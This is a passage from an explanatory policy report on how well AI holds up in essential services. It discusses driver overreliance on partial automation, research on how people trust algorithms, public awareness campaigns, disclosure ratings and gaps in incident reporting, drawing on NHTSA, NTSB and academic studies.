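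In HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, security analyst Anna Corsaro gives the main reason for doubt, which is that regulators designed their rules for machines whose possible failures engineers could list in advance, and engineers can't do this for learned models. Corsaro offers no data on how often this has led to harm, but the gaps in the rules for medical AI support the point.

Sector regulators are probably the right bodies to enforce safety, but they need test methods that none of them has much reason to develop alone. A regulator that oversees one sector also can't easily see a weakness that hospitals, banks and power companies share because they all use the same model. A central body that develops tests and tracks shared suppliers would fill both gaps and leave enforcement to the regulators.

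### Could safer AI make services more dependent on it?

If robustness research makes AI safer, people could become less careful in using it, which would undo part of the benefit. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully. Most later evidence has been more favorable to safety rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws had saved lives, with no sign that drivers became more reckless.

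Organisations may respond more strongly than drivers, because a manager who sees fewer errors can cut the staff who check for them, as the hypothetical ambulance service did when its model improved.

Patients might still be better off overall, and the savings could pay for other care, so the risk doesn't justify keeping AI unreliable to discourage its use. But it does give funders and regulators a reason to attach conditions to their help. For example, a utility that receives public money to improve its AI could have to show, in an unannounced drill each year, that its staff can still run the network without the AI.

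## Does telling the public about AI failures make anyone safer?

The last premise of the argument for robustness research is that public awareness of how AI fails reduces harm. Awareness could teach people to trust AI only where it is reliable, help households and staff prepare for outages, or lead voters and buyers to demand safer systems. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a campaign could persuade households to store water without making anyone a better judge of an AI's advice.

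Most of the evidence is about how people rely on AI, and much of it comes from cars that steer themselves but need a driver to watch the road. Carmakers have warned these drivers for years, in manuals, on screens and with chimes.

### Do warnings keep drivers attentive?

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver has to be ready to take over at any moment. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency excluded about half, for example because another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

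For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view:

| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | Over 1,000 feet |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 510 to 1,030 feet |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 205 to 510 feet |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 205 feet |

These figures show that Autopilot's warnings failed to hold the drivers' attention, even though they had passed the car's attention checks. The figures can't show whether Autopilot crashes more often than other systems or human drivers, because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash.

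In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's alerts and controls. By January 2026, 98.8% of them had the new software (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). But NHTSA had opened an inquiry into the recall four months after Tesla filed it. NHTSA's opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators also told Tesla they could find no difference between the warnings before and after the update.

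Twenty crashes in about four months is well below the earlier rate of roughly 18 a month in the year to August 2023. However, the 20 were only those the agency had found by then, and nobody has published how far the updated cars drove with Autopilot on. The inquiry still appears to be open more than two and a half years later, so there is no official finding on whether the new warnings worked.

A smaller study suggests why more alerts may not produce more attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent a Tesla to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while the louder warnings that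 follow an ignored reminder fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the alerts. The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of the system.

The institute's other study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo with a similar system. All three groups were distracted more often with the system on than when driving unaided. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that distraction also became more likely in two of the groups in the second half of the month.

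In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour shortly after alerting their drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the driver in San Antonio received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second in total, and each glance reset the timer for the next alert. The driver in Philadelphia, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, received an alert 26 seconds before her crash.

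The owner's manual told Ford drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it didn't mention that above 65 miles an hour, the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary vehicle. An awareness campaign could explain specific failures like this one, which give drivers a better reason to watch the road than a general reminder does.

Even specific knowledge may fade, though. *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013), a German simulator study of 51 people, found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reported a more worrying result. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered flawlessly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight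 at it. Explicitly telling some of them about the system's limits didn't prevent the crashes. The drivers knew the car could fail but apparently didn't expect it to fail then.

The car's software also can't warn drivers about trouble it doesn't detect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, which may not notice when glare or fog has degraded its cameras. NHTSA escalated its investigation of the system in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million cars, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

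The NTSB's main remedy is better design, so that safety depends less on what the driver remembers. It wants cameras that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at a phone or through the windscreen.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

A driver who has never seen the car fail may trust it too much, but people who have just seen an algorithm fail may trust it too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with more than 2,000 participants in total. In the first, 361 people used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on their own. More than 60% of those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen it make forecasts and get some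 wrong. The model forecast better than the participants throughout, but even people who had seen it outperform them tended to reject it.

Later work has narrowed this finding. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. So people don't dislike algorithms in general. Berger and colleagues tested the effect of errors directly in *Watch Me Improve* (2021), with 452 participants. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. After seeing both err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, unless the algorithm visibly improved with experience.

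People are also more willing to use an imperfect model when they have some control over its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that about three-quarters of participants chose such a model when they could adjust each forecast slightly, compared with about a third when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged.

The tasks in these experiments were low-stakes and most participants were not experts, so the percentages won't apply to a hospital. The pattern still matters for public awareness, because news coverage shows people an AI's errors without its successes. A reader who learns about the 19 times Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, but not about the injuries the cars avoided, is in much the same position as a participant who has just seen the model make a mistake.

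### Does it help to show accuracy or confidence?

An obvious remedy is to tell people how often a system is right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested this with nearly 2,000 people in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Participants used a model to help them predict the outcomes of speed dates. Those told the model was more accurate followed it more often, but the effect shrank once they had seen for themselves how well it did. Relying on experience in this way is reasonable if people see enough cases. A doctor who sees ten correct answers from a system that is wrong once in 200 has learned very little about how often it fails.

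An average also doesn't show which answers to doubt, though a confidence score for each answer might. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had 72 people guess strangers' incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the score followed the model more when the score was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. One likely reason is that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so a person who overruled a doubtful answer often had no better one.

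Plain statements of uncertainty did better in a study of medical questions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues showed some of their 404 participants answers from a fictional AI search engine that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but." These participants agreed with the system less and got more questions right, partly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Such phrases help only if a system uses them when its answer is likely to be wrong, and language models can be confidently wrong.

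### The cost of trusting too much or too little

Ford's cars illustrate both dangers. Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes and makes others less severe by slowing the car. The NTSB cites research that found the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 miles an hour and under 1% at 39. Yet the Fords' drivers could switch it off. The hands-free system has no similar safety record. Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reports the NTSB's view that it is convenient but doesn't improve safety, because drivers rely on it too much. A driver becomes less safe by turning off the emergency brake after reading that "car AI is unreliable", or by picking up a phone after reading that "car AI saves lives".

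The same holds for medical advice. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans with an AI that gets 200 of them wrong. A campaign about AI failures makes the radiologist more suspicious, and she catches 100 of those errors. But if she also wrongly overrules 100 of the AI's 9,800 correct answers, only about 1% of them, she loses the whole benefit. Awareness therefore has to be selective to help, because general suspicion of an AI that is usually right can easily do more harm than good.

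Fear of one risk can also push people towards a larger one. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in a year. Something similar could happen with robotaxis. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one. People who avoid robotaxis will mostly travel with human drivers, who have far more injury crashes on city streets than Waymo's cars do.

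### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys show that concern about AI is widespread, but people can be concerned about AI without knowing much about it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In November 2026 VandeHei and Allen wrote that "most Americans" were baffled and alarmed by that month's outages, but they cited no poll.

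Pew came closer to measuring knowledge in December 2022, when it gave 11,004 adults a six-question quiz on where they might encounter AI, such as in a fitness tracker or an email filter. Three in ten got every answer right. The quiz tested whether people could recognise AI, which they need to do before they can judge it, but had no questions about how AI goes wrong.

The most useful survey for safety covered specific products. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 600 owners of cars with partial automation. None of the cars was fully self-driving, but 53% of owners with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as if they were. Owners could say they were worried about AI in general and still make this mistake about their own car.

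A better survey would test whether people know if a Ford on cruise control at 70 miles an hour will stop for a parked car, or what a sepsis alert misses. Researchers would then check whether people who answer correctly have fewer accidents. Without such a survey, nobody can tell from a rise in concern whether a campaign has worked.

Public information about AI failures has to compete with messages that aren't always accurate, often from companies with far larger budgets. NHTSA observed that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much. In June, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter, prompted by a Reuters investigation, arguing that misleading safety statistics from Tesla may shape how drivers use Full Self-Driving.

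### Blame and panic buying in November 2026

As flights across the United States began to resume on 13 November 2026, officials were already answering questions about whether SMART, the government's new AI planning tool, had caused the stoppage. Ryan reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found no sign of AI-related interference but had not finished their work. Later explanations concerned routers and a faulty line. In *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, Mathis (2026) calls AI the "chief suspect" in that week's outages and describes a wave of unproven theories about hacking.

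Nobody measured how many people blamed SMART. Suspecting it was reasonable, because the tool had gone nationwide three days earlier, but switching it off would not have fixed the router problem. People who know that AI can fail can't necessarily tell when it has, and they may start to suspect AI of causing every fault, including those with ordinary causes and fixes.

Mathis also reports a "panic-buying spree" but gives no purchase figures. That week, VandeHei and Allen told readers not to panic, but to reset their passwords, keep more cash at home and buy basic emergency supplies, with links to the government's guidance. That guidance, which predates the outages and applies equally to storms, recommends a gallon of water per person per day for several days.

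People who panic may buy exactly the same things as people who prepare, but at a different time. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of water a day and keeps 300 in stock. If 1,000 local households each buy one extra pack over a year, the shop sells only about three more a day. If 400 of those households come on the same afternoon, the last 100 go home without any, and they may include the people who need it most. Advice to prepare is therefore safest in quiet months, because in a crisis it can add to the rush.

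Preparing for outages is worthwhile in principle. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when power failed across the state. Cold killed 161 people, and carbon monoxide, often from generators, grills or cars used for heat, killed 19. Warm bedding, somewhere heated to go, and knowing not to run a generator indoors could prevent some deaths like these. Preparation matters for hospital staff too. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, estimated that the disruption killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

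These numbers show how much harm there is to prevent, but not whether telling people about AI prevents it. Households mostly don't need to know about AI, because a torch works whatever caused the blackout. Hospital staff do need to know that a model can give wrong answers while every screen looks normal. A drill that only simulates a blank screen won't prepare them for that.

### Do informed buyers and voters get safer systems?

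Public ratings can push companies to improve, as crash tests have with carmakers, but the evidence from other fields is less clear than it once seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Their result became a standard example of disclosure that works. Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader traced the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak across southern California and found no sign that the grades had helped.

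Ratings can also change behaviour for the worse. Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients in New York and Pennsylvania led hospitals to operate on healthier patients, while sicker patients did worse. A robotaxi company with a public crash score could similarly improve its score by avoiding difficult streets.

AI is harder to rate than a restaurant kitchen because a model's performance depends on where people use it. Epic's sepsis model performed differently at different hospitals, so a national score would have misled the University of Michigan's hospital. Large hospital groups can ask for a model's results on their own patients, but a patient in an ambulance can't choose a hospital based on its software.

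Publicity gets politicians' attention. According to Claims Journal, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Transportation Secretary in September 2026 asking for action after NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Publicity may also have some effect through the courts. ABC7 News' *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* notes that in August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. But NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot years before the videos, and a letter doesn't itself make cars safer. Public pressure probably helps most where a regulator already has the evidence and the power to act but lacks the will.

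### Reporting failures to people who can fix them

Professionals can act on much more detailed information than the public can, if they receive it. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an unclear instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew who had not heard about it made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

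The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, grew out of that crash. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The system has received more than 2 million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals can't show how common a problem is. Nobody can separate the system's effect from everything else that has made flying safer.

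Near misses matter because they far outnumber injuries. Suppose an AI fault injures someone once in every 100 times it occurs. If staff report only injuries, the first report will come after an average of 100 occurrences. If they also report a tenth of the harmless cases, the average falls to about nine, and the first report will usually come before anyone is hurt.

AI has nothing equivalent across essential services. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases mainly from news stories, so it is likely to miss a fault that a nurse notices and corrects. Stanford's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but more press attention could explain part of the rise.

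| System | Who reports | Near misses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation staff, voluntarily | Yes | Can't show how common a problem is |
| AI Incident Database | Editors and the public, mostly from news | Few | Failures that journalists never hear about |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Carmakers, by law | No | Crashes the carmaker doesn't know about |
| Federal cyber-incident law | Infrastructure operators, under rules CISA writes | No | Errors and breakdowns without an intruder |

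NHTSA's order is the most developed American rule for reporting failures of automation in an essential sector. Carmakers must report certain serious crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars may crash more often with these systems on, but they also send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when federal investigators called. The NTSB concluded that the database is probably incomplete. The totals therefore partly reflect how well each carmaker detects its own crashes, and a company that improved its reporting would appear to become more dangerous.

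The NTSB wants cars to notify their makers automatically and to record whether driver assistance was on. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose a similar American rule but dropped the plan in 2025.

Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require power, water and hospital operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rules in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The law's scope is a larger problem than the delay. It defines an incident as something that harms a system "without lawful authority", so a faulty update or a wrong AI output would probably not count if no intruder was involved. It also excludes threats that never cause actual harm, although aviation collects reports of such near misses.

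Utilities separately have to report major power disturbances to the Department of Energy, but whether they must report an event depends mainly on the size of the disruption. A bad AI forecast that used up most of a grid's reserve on a cold evening, without cutting anyone off, could go unreported. Other utilities that use the same forecasting model would then have no warning before facing similar weather, much as TWA's pilots had none.
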